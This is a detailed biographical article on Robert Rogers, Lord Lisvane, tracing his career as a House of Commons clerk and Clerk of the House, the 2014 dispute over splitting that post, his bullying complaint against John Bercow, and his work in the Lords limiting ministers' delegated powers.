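# Robert Rogers, Lord Lisvane: from Commons Clerk to crossbench peer

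## From assistant clerk to Clerk Assistant, 1972 to 2011

Robert Rogers (born 1950) worked for 42 years on the staff of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the British Parliament, and finished as Clerk of the House, its most senior official. Since December 2014 he has been a member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, with the title Lord Lisvane and no party allegiance. Readers of AI policy usually know him as chair of the Lords committee that reported in 2023 on artificial intelligence in weapon systems. He came to that subject with expertise in Parliament, which he had gained as a clerk.

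### What a Commons clerk does

Clerks advise MPs on procedure, such as how to amend a bill or word a question so that a minister has to answer it. Senior clerks also sit at the Table of the House, in front of the Speaker, who chairs debates, and whisper advice when proceedings become confused. Sir Alan Haselhurst, a former deputy Speaker, once lost his way in the papers for a set of Lords amendments, and Rogers quietly talked him through it. Haselhurst told the story in July 2014, when MPs paid tribute to the retiring Clerk in a debate printed in Hansard (2014), the official record.

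Clerks belong to the House Service, the politically neutral staff of the Commons, rather than the civil service. As Sir Peter Tapsell reminded MPs in that debate, the Clerk owes loyalty only to the House. Clerks must be impartial because they advise opposing sides. A clerk may explain to a minister how to get a bill through and then explain to an opponent how to hold it up, and neither would come back if the advice were biased or the clerk broke their confidence. Andrew Lansley, who had managed the government's business in the Commons, said he could trust Rogers with any problem. Nigel Dodds and Elfyn Llwyd, from small Northern Irish and Welsh parties, thanked him for treating them fairly. Retirement speeches tend to be generous, but these MPs wanted incompatible things from the same official, and a partisan clerk would have struggled to please them all.

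A clerk can be neutral between parties without being neutral between the Commons and the government. Rogers spent much of his career trying to make the House more effective, and a more effective House is usually more awkward for ministers of any party.

He did a good deal of that in select committees. A select committee is a cross-party group of members that picks its own subjects, takes written and oral evidence and publishes a report, to which the government replies. The Commons has used such committees for centuries, but the present system of committees monitoring government departments dates from 1979, according to UK Parliament's *30 years of departmental select committees* (2009). By 2009 there were 19, each examining a department's spending, administration and policy, along with its regulators and other public bodies.

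According to Lucinda Maer's *Select Committee development and reform* (2019), the Procedure Committee proposed the change in 1978. Norman St John-Stevas, then the Conservative spokesman on Commons business, promised to carry it out, and did so after his party won the 1979 election. Party whips, who manage discipline and votes, had long disliked such committees because members who hear the same evidence together for months tend to start agreeing with each other.

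Interviewed on the Hansard Society podcast *Parliament Matters* (2023), Lord Lisvane said that members of successful committees set their party politics aside. They can then recommend things that no party leadership would dare to propose, he said, citing the Home Affairs Committee's call to reclassify certain drugs. Committees can also press a witness until they get an answer, which is hard to do across the floor of the chamber. The journalist Peter Riddell, in *Peter Riddell on the progress of a Parliamentary reform*, judged that the committees were essentially for scrutiny and had no power over decisions or legislation. He thought that St John-Stevas had done them a disservice by exaggerating their likely role.

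Rogers told the historian Peter Hennessy (2015) that a committee's clerk runs a small staff, deals with the press, keeps up with the specialist advisers and helps the chair hold the members together politically. Clerks also commonly draft the report, which the members then amend and agree. Because the report belongs to the committee, any clerk's influence is hard to measure from outside.

### The Defence Committee and Westland

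Rogers joined the Commons in 1972, after a short spell at the Ministry of Defence. According to most biographies, including Middle Temple's *The Lord Lisvane KCB*, he started as an assistant clerk, the junior grade. Agbonlahor (2013), who interviewed him for *Civil Service World*, writes that he arrived that July as secretary to the British delegation to the European Parliament. Both accounts may be right, since assistant clerk is a grade and secretary a posting, though Britain did not join the European Communities until January 1973.

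Early in his career he worked for a trade and industry sub-committee, a forerunner of the departmental committees. For a fisheries inquiry in 1977 he spent three weeks on a Royal Navy protection vessel and joined a party that boarded a Russian trawler. The Russians set course for Murmansk with the British still aboard, but eventually agreed to go to Plymouth. He later spent six years as clerk of the Defence Committee during the Cold War, and drew on that experience in 2023.

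The Westland affair was the hardest test of those years. In the winter of 1985–86 Margaret Thatcher's Cabinet split over who should rescue Westland, a failing British helicopter maker. Michael Heseltine, the Defence Secretary, wanted a European consortium, while Thatcher and Leon Brittan, the Trade and Industry Secretary, were thought to favour an American company. Someone leaked a letter from the Solicitor General that damaged Heseltine's case. Heseltine resigned, and Brittan later resigned over the leak.

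The opposition asked for a special committee to investigate, but on 15 January 1986 MPs voted for Thatcher's motion, which left the matter to the existing departmental committees, as Hansard's *Adjournment (Summer)* records. The Defence Committee began taking evidence at once, but Brittan would say little when he appeared, and the government refused to send key officials. A news report listed as Learning on Screen's *Westland affair* (1986) put their number at three. Armstrong's *Westland* minute, which Sir Robert Armstrong, the Cabinet Secretary, prepared for the committee's clerk, covers five people. It offers Armstrong, who had run the official leak inquiry, as a witness in place of the officials whose part in the leak was in question.

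The committee also faced pressure from within. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Aerospace* entry describes a Downing Street note recording that only one government MP was still pursuing the Brittan issue, and that the chairman thought it best not to force matters, in the hope of bringing him round. A clerk has no vote, but he can keep the evidence straight and find wording that people who disagree will accept.

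The committee published *Westland plc: the Government's Decision-making* that July. In a debate on 25 July, an MP thanked "Robert Rogers and other Clerks" and called their work "philologically elegant" (Hansard, 1986). Rogers had read Old Norse and Anglo-Saxon at Oxford. The government replied to the report in October. According to Ceefax (1986), the BBC's text news service, it said that a select committee was no place to inquire into the conduct of individual civil servants, that officials should not answer questions of that kind, and that ministers did not accept that Armstrong had failed to give a clear lead.

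There is some evidence that this was partly Rogers's doing. In 2014 Sir Alan Beith, chair of the Liaison Committee, which is made up mainly of select committee chairs, quoted a colleague who credited Rogers with keeping the committee conducting the inquiry "on an even keel". That recollection came nearly thirty years later, but the thanks of July 1986 were given at the time, when MPs did not routinely name clerks in debate. The inquiry also exposed the weakness in the 1979 system. Although the House had given the committee the job, the government could still decide which of its own officials would appear.

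### "Shifting the Balance"

Rogers went on to the European Legislation Committee, which examined proposals from Brussels. Jim Hood, its chairman, remembered a visit to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg where one MP was using up the judges' time with a speech. Rogers passed Hood a note suggesting that he might wish to ask the member to ask his question, which Hood put as "Shut up." From 1992 to 1995 Rogers also advised the president of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, according to Government Exchange's *The Lord Lisvane KCB DL*. He became a Principal Clerk in 1998, and as Principal Clerk of Select Committees he wrote the first draft of the Liaison Committee report *Shifting the Balance*, published on 2 March 2000.

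Its main target was the whips' control over appointments. In practice they supplied the names of the MPs who would sit on each committee, so the government had a large say in who scrutinised it. Robert Sheldon, who chaired the Liaison Committee, set out the case in a debate that November, recorded in Hansard (2000). His main example was Nicholas Winterton, a Conservative who had chaired the Health Committee. The Conservative whips had removed him by inventing a rule that no Conservative could serve for a third Parliament. Sheldon was then about to begin his fourth Parliament as chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, and nobody objected.

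The committee proposed that a small panel of senior MPs should put names to the House, with the whips reduced to making suggestions. It also asked for:

- half an hour in the chamber each week for a recent committee report, opening with five minutes from a minister and five from the committee's chair
- six days a year, up from three, for debates on spending linked to committee reports
- regular checks on what had become of earlier recommendations
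- more staff, including a central unit to help committees read the government's accounts
- extra pay or office money for chairs, so that committee work could be a career to rival junior ministerial office.

Ministers rejected most of the report. Margaret Beckett, Leader of the House, told committee chairs that the existing system was free of government interference and that any government trying to control select committees would be "profoundly unwise" (Public Finance, *Committees are neutral, says Beckett*, 2000). Many backbenchers disagreed. *Select Committees And The Executive* (2000), a motion by the Labour MP Gordon Prentice, welcomed the report and called the whips' control wrong in principle. It drew 245 signatures, three of which were later withdrawn.

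MPs adopted the ideas piecemeal, each time after a political shock. In 2001 the government tried to drop two independent-minded chairs, Gwyneth Dunwoody and Donald Anderson, and MPs voted its lists down. Robin Cook, the new Leader of the House, used the defeat to win more resources for committees, salaries for their chairs and a set of core tasks. He narrowly lost the vote on changing how members were appointed. Maer points to organising by Labour whips, and adds that the Conservatives also voted against the change. Yet Hansard's *Shifting the Balance* records that in February 2001 the Conservative front bench had itself moved a motion calling the report the right basis for developing the committees. The whips lost control of most appointments only in 2010, after the scandal over MPs' expenses.

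Beith credited Rogers's draft with foreseeing nearly all of this, including the hearings at which committees question candidates for major public posts and the Scrutiny Unit that supports committees. That was somewhat too generous, since the Treasury Committee was already holding such hearings when Sheldon spoke, and the 2000 report proposed a different method of selection from the one adopted in 2010. The report would have let a few senior colleagues make the choice. Under the 2010 system, proposed by a committee under the Labour MP Tony Wright, the whole House elects the chairs by secret ballot and each party elects its own committee members. Rogers and the Liaison Committee did diagnose the problem correctly, and they published their diagnosis ten years before the House acted on it.

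### The 2009 list

Rogers then served as Secretary of the House of Commons Commission, which oversees the administration of the House, from 2001 to 2004, according to his *Written evidence submitted by Sir Robert Rogers KCB*. The official notice *Clerk of the House of Commons* (2011) lists him as Clerk of the Journals, responsible for the formal record of the House's decisions, in 2004–05; head of the Table Office, where MPs hand in their questions, in 2005–06; and Clerk of Legislation from 2006 to 2009. As Clerk of Legislation, he implemented changes to how bills were handled. Jack Straw, a former Leader of the House, also credited him with building up what had been surprisingly thin contacts with the people who draft laws and the judges who interpret them.

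In 2009, during the expenses scandal, he wrote a list of ways to improve Commons procedures. In 2014 William Hague, then Leader of the House, called it a "75-point menu". On the Hansard Society's podcast in 2023, Lisvane remembered it as "the 30 point plan", but said he could not be sure of the number. The list does not seem to be public. It is not in the written evidence printed with *Rebuilding the House* (2009), the report of the House of Commons Reform Committee, known as the Wright committee. There may have been a long version and a short one. If there was only one, Hague's figure is safer, since he gave it without hedging and nine years earlier.

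Lisvane was still Clerk of Legislation when ten candidates competed to become Speaker in June 2009, although he recalled being Clerk Assistant, the second most senior clerk. He took up that post on 1 October, according to UK Parliament's *New appointment of Clerk Assistant of the Commons* (2009). He says he circulated the list quite widely, so it was available to more people than the eventual winner, John Bercow. This matters because Lisvane, as an official, had to be neutral in the contest.

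The urgent question was the item that made a visible difference. On any sitting day, any MP may ask the Speaker to require a minister to come and answer on something that has just arisen. The procedure already existed and the Speaker alone decided whether to allow a question, so reviving it needed no vote or government consent. Bercow's predecessor allowed two in his last year. Bercow allowed 177 in his first five years, or about 35 a year, according to UK Parliament's *Speaker's fifth 'birthday' of election to office* (2014).

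The political scientist Philip Cowley writes in Queen Mary University of London's *John Bercow's historic power shift from government to parliament* that this reform was among the ideas Bercow received when he asked his key advisers for suggestions soon after taking office, and that he came to see it as his greatest achievement. That fits Lisvane's account, in which he proposed the idea and the Speaker "grabbed it with enthusiasm". The two men later fell out badly. Lisvane has never disowned the reform, but he warns that urgent questions lose their force if they become routine.

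Hague also credited the list with the Prime Minister's appearances before the Liaison Committee. That cannot be quite right, because the Institute for Government notes that the committee had won regular sessions with the Prime Minister in 2002. Perhaps the list suggested improvements to those sessions.

### Woodcraft, organisms and a textbook

Rogers told Hennessy that a clerk's skill lies in finding the parliamentary step closest to what a member wants politically. He called this woodcraft, a mixture of learning and instinct. Jacob Rees-Mogg gave MPs an example in 2014. When he asked about a motion he was thinking of tabling, Rogers told him it had not been used recently, meaning since 1751. Rogers did not treat the gap as a reason to refuse, as a more cautious official might have.

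His other favourite saying is that Parliament is an organism and not an organisation, because organisms are "reactive, cussed, unpredictable". He told MPs this in December 2014, in the House of Commons Governance Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), and Jack Straw, the chair, asked whether the House was not really both. Rogers immediately agreed that it had an organisational framework, which supported an organism. This makes the saying much less paradoxical, but it is still a practical warning that anyone planning a change to the Commons has to reckon with 650 members who each do the job differently and whom nobody can order about. Lisvane also distrusts the word "reform", which he says only means change that the person using the word approves of. He prefers to ask what Parliament should be doing and whether it could do it better.

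His main published work is *How Parliament Works*, a textbook written with Rhodri Walters, a senior clerk in the House of Lords. It had reached its sixth edition by 2006 and is now in its eighth, edited by Tom Goldsmith and Nicolas Besly, according to GP Governance's *Lord Lisvane*. Angela Eagle told MPs in 2014 that it was the most requested book in the Commons Library, just ahead of Tony Blair's memoirs. Bercow recalled that, soon after becoming Speaker, he took a constituent's complicated constitutional theory to Rogers and learned that the answer was on page 46 of the signed copy of the book he had received two weeks earlier. Rogers also compiled two lighter collections of parliamentary facts and insults, *Order! Order!* and *Who Goes Home?*.

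As Clerk Assistant he ran a department of about 550 people with a budget of £70 million. He later called this a very effective apprenticeship. When Sir Malcolm Jack announced his retirement as Clerk in 2011, five people applied for the post. Bercow told the House on 30 June that a panel of senior MPs and one outside assessor had interviewed all five and unanimously recommended Rogers (Hansard, 2011).

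## Clerk of the House, 2011 to 2014, and the dispute over splitting the post

When Rogers took office on 1 October 2011, his post combined two jobs. As Clerk of the House, he advised the Speaker and MPs on procedure and on privilege, the special legal rights that protect Parliament's work, and he edited *Erskine May*, the standard manual on both. As Chief Executive, he ran the House Service, which had about 2,000 staff and a budget of more than £200 million. He also held two legal offices, which the Conservative MP Jesse Norman included in a list of the Clerk's duties during a debate printed in Hansard's *Select Committee on Governance of the House* (2014). As accounting officer, he answered for the House's finances. As corporate officer, he signed its contracts and held its property, which made him the legal owner of Big Ben, according to the BBC's *Commons clerk criticises John Bercow proposal*.

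The combined post grew out of a 1990 review by Sir Robin Ibbs, which found that the House had no effective planning and no proper financial controls. Michael Braithwaite in 1999 and Sir Kevin Tebbit in 2007 reviewed the arrangement, and both advised keeping the two jobs together. Rogers knew the argument well because he had led the staff team that supported Braithwaite. Tebbit also wanted the Clerk to have a deputy with commercial experience, a suggestion that was raised again in 2014.

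On his first day, Rogers gave up the Clerk's traditional role as head of the department that employed most of the clerks. He wanted the caterers, librarians and maintenance staff to see the Clerk as head of the whole House Service rather than as someone who favoured the clerks.

### The record, by his account and by others'

In written evidence of November 2014, Rogers listed two dozen achievements from his three years. He was arguing for the survival of the post he had just left, so this is an advocate's list, though much of it is specific enough to check. He said that the House Service had:

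- completed a savings programme without cutting services to MPs or the public
- started a Digital Office, and put written questions and their answers online
- moved most select committees off paper
- merged three purchasing units into one
- set up an apprenticeship scheme for young people with poor job prospects, all of whose first recruits went on to jobs in the House Service.

Of those first apprentices, 80% were women and 80% came from ethnic minorities.

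He also claimed to have begun the restoration of the Palace of Westminster, "gripping" its future needs for the first time in over a century. In Hansard's *Restoration and Renewal Debate* (2022), he recalled that he and David Beamish, his opposite number in the Lords, had commissioned a survey of the building's condition in 2011 because they refused to be another generation that put the problem off. In a speech printed in Hansard's *Holocaust Memorial Bill*, he said that this was the first such survey and that its main conclusion, in March 2012, was that doing nothing was not an option. Only the two Houses could decide to act on the survey, and he added that little or nothing had happened in the 13 years since.

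MPs endorsed much of this record when they paid tribute to Rogers on 16 July 2014. According to Hansard, William Hague singled out the savings programme. John Thurso, the Liberal Democrat chair of the Finance and Services Committee, said that management had gone from "gifted amateurism" to "thoroughly competent professionalism". Thurso's opinion deserves more weight than most, because he had watched Rogers at work on the House of Commons Commission and had dealt with the House's finances himself. He also said that his committee had wanted MPs to be able to debate and amend the House's own financial plan but could find no procedure for it, and that Rogers had provided one.

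Angela Eagle, the shadow Leader of the House, credited Rogers with a Management Board split equally between men and women, but he said in his own evidence that women made up 44% of it. He also said that the House was printing 80 million pages a year in 2011, whereas Elfyn Llwyd had told MPs the figure was 8.5 million, so one of these figures was probably wrong by a factor of about ten.

Rogers admitted to few failures. A long dispute over staff pay had ended in the High Court. He told the House of Commons Governance Committee that the key decision came before his time, but that with hindsight he would have handled "the pay business" a little differently. In his written evidence, he also acknowledged that some middle and junior managers were slow to respond.

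### The search for a successor

On 30 April 2014, Bercow read out a letter from Rogers announcing that he would retire at the end of August (Hansard, 2014). Rogers wrote that the House was more independent-minded and a better check on government than he had ever known it. He thanked MPs for their support and friendship, "especially" the occupants of the Chair. MPs applauded, which Bercow conceded might be unparliamentary.

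Nothing in the letter suggested a quarrel. But at the end of the July tributes, the Conservative MP Michael Fabricant said Rogers's working life behind closed doors had not always been easy. He alleged that Bercow had sworn at Rogers in front of others at least once, and spelled out the word. Bercow answered from the Chair that the remark "suffered from the disadvantage of being wrong". The House then passed the motion of thanks.

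By then the search for a new Clerk was well under way. Andrew Lansley, who sat on the Commission at the time, later told MPs that it had agreed in April to review whether the two jobs should stay combined. But it had decided that it could not lawfully or practically separate them before Rogers left, so it advertised the combined post. Bercow had wanted a split from the start, and the Institute for Government's *Commons divisions* cites reports that Lansley and Rogers had resisted it.

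Bercow chaired the selection panel. Its other members were Lansley, Thurso, Eagle, the Labour MP Margaret Hodge and, from outside the House, the Parliamentary Ombudsman Dame Julie Mellor. On 30 July it chose Carol Mills, who ran the department that provides services to the Australian Parliament. The news caused an outcry in August, and Betty Boothroyd, a former Speaker, was among those who doubted that Mills could advise on British procedure.

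Norman told MPs in a debate on 10 September that the House had advertised for one job and filled another. He said the advertisement led with constitutional matters, yet the panel had chosen an administrator who was not qualified for the procedural work. He also complained that the panel was smaller than the one in 2011, and that Bercow had sent the nomination to Downing Street while MPs were away. Lansley said that Mills had interviewed well but did not know enough procedure, and that most of the panel had overruled him. He accused Bercow of trying to water down the knowledge that the job description required. Bercow's spokeswoman had already said in August that the panel, not the Speaker, had made the choice.

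Some of the critics had opposed Bercow for years, as the BBC noted, but people outside that group also objected. Margaret Beckett, a Labour former Leader of the House, said she would have no part in undermining the Speaker and was open to separating the jobs, but she still supported a fresh look.

In August Bercow wrote to Sir Alan Duncan, a senior Conservative, that the House should separate the two roles as soon as practicable. Rogers, with days left in office, also wrote to Duncan. He called two posts of equal rank the "wrong answer" and proposed a chief operating officer who would report to the Clerk, which needed no change in the law.

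Bercow announced a "modest pause" in the recruitment on 1 September, the day after Rogers retired. He said in his statement (Hansard, 2014) that the panel could not have recommended two posts without legislation, and that the Management Board would share out the Clerk's duties for the time being. Bercow had argued publicly for two posts only after his panel had chosen someone suited to one of them, so the proposal looked like a way of rescuing the appointment, though there may have been a good case for it. On 10 September MPs set up the eight-member Governance Committee, chaired by Jack Straw, to settle the matter.

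### One post or two

Rogers's main argument was that almost every management decision in the Commons is also a parliamentary one. He gave the example of security, where each extra check to protect the building from terrorists makes it harder for citizens to reach their MPs. If two equal officials shared such decisions, he said, MPs could play one off against the other, and the officials could do the same to MPs. He wanted one person to have final responsibility and to answer to the House.

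He also feared that splitting the post would divide the single House Service. The Clerk would have to keep charge of the staff who support debates and committees, so a separate chief executive would in effect run a second service made up of everyone else. Staff would then find it harder to move between departments, and those outside the clerks' department told the committee that they already saw little chance of reaching the top.

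Peter Hain, Leader of the House from 2003 to 2005, put the opposite case in *Select Committee On Governance Of The House Of Commons*, his speech in the September debate. He said that the Clerk's procedural duties took up most of the working day, so management came second, and that employment law, contracts and risk control called for different skills from advice on procedure. In his view the House had "a part-time Clerk and a part-time chief executive".

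Rogers had given the committee an analysis of his own diary, which put 44% of his time on chief executive work, 31% on clerk work and about a quarter on work that combined the two. If that is roughly right, Hain was wrong about how Rogers spent his day. The figures do not refute the charge that both jobs were part-time, or measure how well he used his time. Rogers called the exercise "pretty impressionistic" and said he could almost have put 100% in the combined category. He also said he did administrative work on his iPad while sitting in the Chamber, which Hain could fairly have taken as management fitting around procedure.

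MPs' complaints are better evidence. Straw told the House in January 2015 that as an MP he had rarely heard criticism of the core parliamentary services, but had heard many complaints about visitor queues, computers, room bookings and maintenance. His favourite example was the refurbishment of the Commons gym, which ran months late. He understood that its cost had quadrupled after officials kept changing the specification. He had recently had to cross the estate in his gym kit, looking for a working shower. His speech is in Hansard's *House of Commons Governance Debate* (2015).

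This supports Hain's view that management needed more attention. It does not show that the House needed a chief executive equal to the Clerk, since it already had a director of facilities recruited from outside. Straw thought the problem was that nobody senior was clearly responsible for stopping a bad decision.

One of Rogers's own stories also supports this. When an MP complained about mice, Rogers had the director of facilities, another senior manager, the pest controllers and the MP in a meeting by 2.30 that afternoon. He told the story to show that the House Service responded when it mattered. Ian Paisley, a member of the committee, said MPs took such problems to the Clerk because they did not know the managers below him.

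Rogers had the better of the argument on accountability. Hain said it was a red herring to ask which official would be senior, because both would answer to the Speaker. But Rogers thought the House's chief adviser should answer to the House as a whole, and he doubted Speakers were equipped to supervise managers. MPs do not choose a Speaker for administrative ability, and he pointed out that none of the ten candidates in 2009 had said anything about how they saw the administration. The Management Board told the House of Commons Governance Committee that it too considered equal posts unworkable. Its members were Rogers's former colleagues and had their own positions to think about, but they would also have had to work under two bosses.

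It is harder to settle whether one person could have all the necessary skills. Rogers cited his experience outside the Commons, including rescuing a charity in difficulty and serving on a police authority. Sir George Young, another former Leader of the House, thought Rogers had plainly managed both jobs. In Hansard's *Select Committee on Governance of the House Debate* (2014), he asked whether the House could count on finding another such person, and suggested a chief operating officer as a middle course. Rogers supported the same idea, which was a partial concession because it accepted that the Clerk needed more management help than he had been getting.

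### What the House adopted

The committee heard 59 witnesses and reported unanimously on 17 December 2014. MPs approved its main proposals without a vote on 22 January 2015, according to UK Parliament's *Governance report debated* (2015). The table compares them with what Rogers had proposed.

| | Rogers's proposal | The committee's plan, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Most senior official | Clerk, who is also Chief Executive | Clerk, who is head of the House Service but not Chief Executive |
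| Second post | Chief operating officer under the Clerk, possibly an existing director | Director General under the Clerk, with autonomy over services |
| Board for daily business | Chief operating officer could take the chair | Director General takes the chair |
| Members of the Commission | Five MPs, three or four officials, two outsiders | Seven MPs, two officials, two outsiders |
| Chair of the Commission | Chair of the Finance Committee, with the Speaker no longer a member | Speaker |

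The changes to the Commission mattered to Rogers almost as much as the Clerk's post. He had described the Commission as "trapped in the legislative amber of the 1970s". Its members were all MPs, and officials with business to discuss waited on benches outside. The Management Board would work hard on a strategy, he said, and the Commission would say "Oh yes, fine" and take little further interest. The committee agreed that officials and outsiders should sit alongside MPs. It did not accept his plan to remove the Speaker from the Commission, which he had proposed because of the growing demands on the Speaker's time. MPs made only one change to the committee's package, which was to have the chairs of the finance and administration committees elected rather than appointed by the Commission.

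Rogers got most of what he wanted on the main question. The Clerk stayed at the top of a single service, and the new manager, the Director General, reported to the Clerk. Oliver Heald, a Conservative member of the committee, said the Director General would have "clearly delineated autonomous responsibilities" for services. The Director General would also sit on the Commission and could go directly to the Speaker, which gave the post more independence than an ordinary deputy has.

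Julian Lewis, a Conservative who favoured separation, asked Straw what would happen if the two officials disagreed about management. Straw said the matter would go to the Speaker and the Commission would resolve it. The Clerk would therefore no longer have the final say in such a dispute. Straw admitted the arrangement was somewhat ambiguous and relied on goodwill. Lewis, in *Governance of the House of Commons*, nevertheless praised him for reconciling "two apparently irreconcilable views". Hain supported the plan too, though he worried that traditionalists would treat it as permission to carry on as before.

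The Commission formally ended the recruitment process that had put Mills forward. In March 2015 Bercow announced that a new panel had unanimously chosen David Natzler, the acting Clerk, and that the search for a Director General had begun (Hansard, 2015).

### The complaint against Bercow

Rogers, by then Lord Lisvane, made a formal complaint of bullying against Bercow on 22 January 2020. Parliament had created an independent complaints scheme in 2018 and opened it to older cases in October 2019. That November, Bercow retired as Speaker and Lisvane first asked about complaining. Newspapers linked the complaint to reports that Bercow might receive a peerage.

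*The Conduct of Mr John Bercow* (2022) reports the outcome of Lisvane's complaint. It was published by the Independent Expert Panel, which has no MP members and hears appeals under the scheme. Lisvane made 18 allegations about events between February 2012 and March 2014. An investigator recommended upholding nine, but the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, who decides such cases, upheld 14. In the other four, the Commissioner accepted Lisvane's account but judged that the behaviour, though sometimes insulting, was not serious enough to break the rules. The Panel rejected Bercow's appeal against all 14 findings.

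Most of the evidence came from notes that Lisvane typed at work soon after the events. They describe tirades, several lasting about 15 minutes, in which Bercow called him incompetent, mocked his background and said appointing him had been a mistake. The Panel also had a resignation letter that Lisvane drafted after six months as Clerk but never sent, in which he complained of Bercow's "rude and insulting behaviour". The thanks in his 2014 letter therefore seem to have been a courtesy.

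The findings about several private meetings rest on the notes and Lisvane's word. Other findings have independent support, most of all those about a meeting in January 2014. Lisvane had misdated his note of it, and Bercow emphasised the mistake, but three senior MPs remembered Bercow abusing or demeaning Lisvane there, and two of them went to check on Lisvane afterwards. However, two people at a meeting in May 2013 denied that Bercow had abused Lisvane. The Panel gave their evidence little weight because it often conflicted with that of witnesses the Panel found more credible. The Commissioner also found that Lisvane had raised his voice aggressively at a meeting in September 2013, after Bercow provoked him.

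According to Lisvane's note of a meeting in July 2013, Bercow attacked him as Chief Executive and said he wanted to separate that role from the Clerk's and appoint a woman from an ethnic minority to run the House Service. An MP present remembered a heated exchange on the subject, but Bercow thought it had not come up. Bercow's wish for two posts was therefore connected to hostility towards Lisvane, who held both. That does not make the idea wrong, and Hain told MPs in a speech published in *Point Of Order* that he had come to the same view years earlier as Leader of the House.

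Bercow denied all the allegations and called Lisvane's account malicious distortion or invention. He described himself as a reformer working with a traditionalist, and said they had argued robustly, especially about diversity. The Panel concluded that Bercow had lied in his evidence. It did not decide who was right about diversity or whether he had been a successful Speaker.

Two other former colleagues, Angus Sinclair and Kate Emms, had also complained, and the Panel upheld 21 allegations across the three cases. It called Bercow a "serial bully" and a "serial liar" and reprimanded him by publishing its report on 8 March 2022. It would have sought his expulsion if he had still been an MP, and it recommended that he should never again hold a pass to Parliament.

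Bercow called the outcome "a travesty of justice", according to Channel 4 News' *John Bercow found to be ‘a serial bully’ and ‘liar’* (2022). He refused to make what he called "faux apologies", and Lisvane accused him of "hysterical petulance", as The Independent reported. Bercow did not appeal against the sanction.

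## Work in the Lords since 2015: ministerial powers and constitutional reform

Soon after Rogers retired as Clerk, David Cameron, then Prime Minister, nominated him for a life peerage. He became a peer in December 2014, according to Constitution Reform Group's *Lord Lisvane KCB DL*, and TheyWorkForYou dates his entry to the Lords to 22 January 2015. Two existing members accompany each new peer into the chamber, and his were Betty Boothroyd and Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice who became an ally on ministerial powers. After Judge died in 2023, Lisvane called him a friend, guide and mentor in a tribute reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Death of a Member* (2023).

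As a crossbencher, Lisvane belongs to no party group and has no whip. Crossbenchers do not agree a common line among themselves either, as the Earl of Devon, also a crossbencher, told peers in a speech printed in Westminster Brief's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill*. Lisvane had no party as a Clerk, but in the Lords he could argue in public, table amendments and vote on them. In an early 2017 speech, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Lisvane debates involving the Leader of the House*, he told the Lords that leaving the European Union was not the outcome he had wished for when he cast his vote, which no serving Clerk could have said.

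UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* gives his committee posts. In July 2026 it listed nothing later than these.

| Committee | Dates | Its work |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform | June 2015 to July 2019 | Checks the powers that bills would give ministers |
| Ecclesiastical | November 2015 to May 2024 | Examines Church of England legislation |
| Secondary Legislation Scrutiny | July 2019 to January 2023 | Examines the regulations that ministers make |
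| AI in Weapon Systems (chair) | January to November 2023 | Inquiry into autonomous weapons |
| Hybrid Instruments | January to April 2026 | Considers objections to regulations that single out particular private interests |

### How ministers come to make law

Members can amend a bill as it goes through several stages in each House. The resulting Act often lets a minister fill in the details by regulations, usually in a document called a statutory instrument, which members cannot amend. Under the negative procedure, an instrument stands unless either House votes against it. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses have to approve it.

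Critics object to ministers using delegated legislation to make policy, not to delegated legislation itself. The Lords Constitution Committee accepts that it lets Parliament concentrate on policy and leave the details to ministers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of 'Henry VIII' powers by successive governments*.

The Hansard Society defines a skeleton bill as one that contains powers rather than policy. For example, a bill might let ministers license a trade without specifying who needs a licence or what happens to people who work without one. Parliament debates the bill without knowing these details, which come later in regulations that members can only accept or reject.

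A Henry VIII power lets a minister use regulations to change an Act of Parliament. The name refers to the king's preference for legislating by proclamation. The broadest of these powers let a minister change even the Act that contains them, which Parliament has only just finished debating. Lisvane treats Henry VIII powers as a separate problem from vague powers because they let a minister undo what Parliament has already decided.

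Lisvane told peers in 2022 that the real losers are citizens and businesses, who cannot comment on a law or prepare for it until they know what it will require of them. He also warned the governing party that its opponents would one day inherit the same ministerial powers. Both points are in Parallel Parliament's *Legislation* (2022).

The Lords' scrutiny of delegated legislation matters because the Commons does so little. Lisvane's textbook called Commons scrutiny of it a "legislative black hole". In October 2015 peers refused to approve regulations on tax credits that MPs had supported, and the government asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Leader of the Lords, to review the Lords' powers. Lisvane opposed taking statutory instruments away from the Lords altogether. He said ministers could have put the tax credit changes into a bill already before Parliament, and that they should show a lasting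 change of culture before peers gave up any powers.

### "Appropriate" or "necessary"

His biggest attempt to limit these powers came with the European Union (Withdrawal) Bill, which copied EU law into domestic law so that it would survive Brexit. Some of the copied law would no longer work, because it relied on EU bodies or on cooperation from other member states. Clause 7, as quoted in Lib Dem Voice's *Play-by-play account of last week's defeat on the Withdrawal Bill*, therefore let a minister use regulations to make whatever provision "the Minister considers appropriate" to prevent, remedy or mitigate such failures. With some listed exceptions, these regulations could do anything an Act could do.

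On 25 April 2018 Lisvane, with co-sponsors from the three main parties, moved an amendment to replace "the Minister considers appropriate" with "is necessary". The new wording would have raised the standard and stopped the minister from being the judge of whether it was met. LSE's *The Lords have just raised the bar on the defence of rights* (2018) described the result as a shift from subjective discretion to objective necessity. A court could then have asked whether a change was necessary, rather than whether the minister had reasonable grounds for thinking it appropriate.

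Lord Keen, a minister, gave an example of what the government wanted to protect. A European directive let member states go to court to recover cultural objects. If the UK simply copied it, EU countries could still sue people in Britain, but the UK would have no matching right abroad. Most people would think it sensible to repeal such a one-sided rule, but it is harder to call repeal necessary, since British courts could still apply the rule.

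Lisvane replied that the bill could define "necessary". It already took 39 lines to define a deficiency, he said, and a few more could cover such things as avoiding needless public spending or legal uncertainty. He also argued that where several corrections would each cure a problem, each could count as necessary, which stretches the word's meaning. His speeches are in Parallel Parliament's *All 11 Lord Lisvane contributions to the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018). Offering a definition was a good answer to the charge that his amendment was unworkable, but a generous enough definition would have made "necessary" mean almost the same as "appropriate". The outside check was the more valuable half of the amendment, because it would still have applied even if "necessary" were loosely defined.

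Ministers offered instead to publish a statement of their "good reasons" for each set of regulations. The Delegated Powers Committee, of which Lisvane was a member, thought this a very low threshold, since it expected ministers to have good reasons for everything they did. A minister who failed to make the statement would only have had to explain why.

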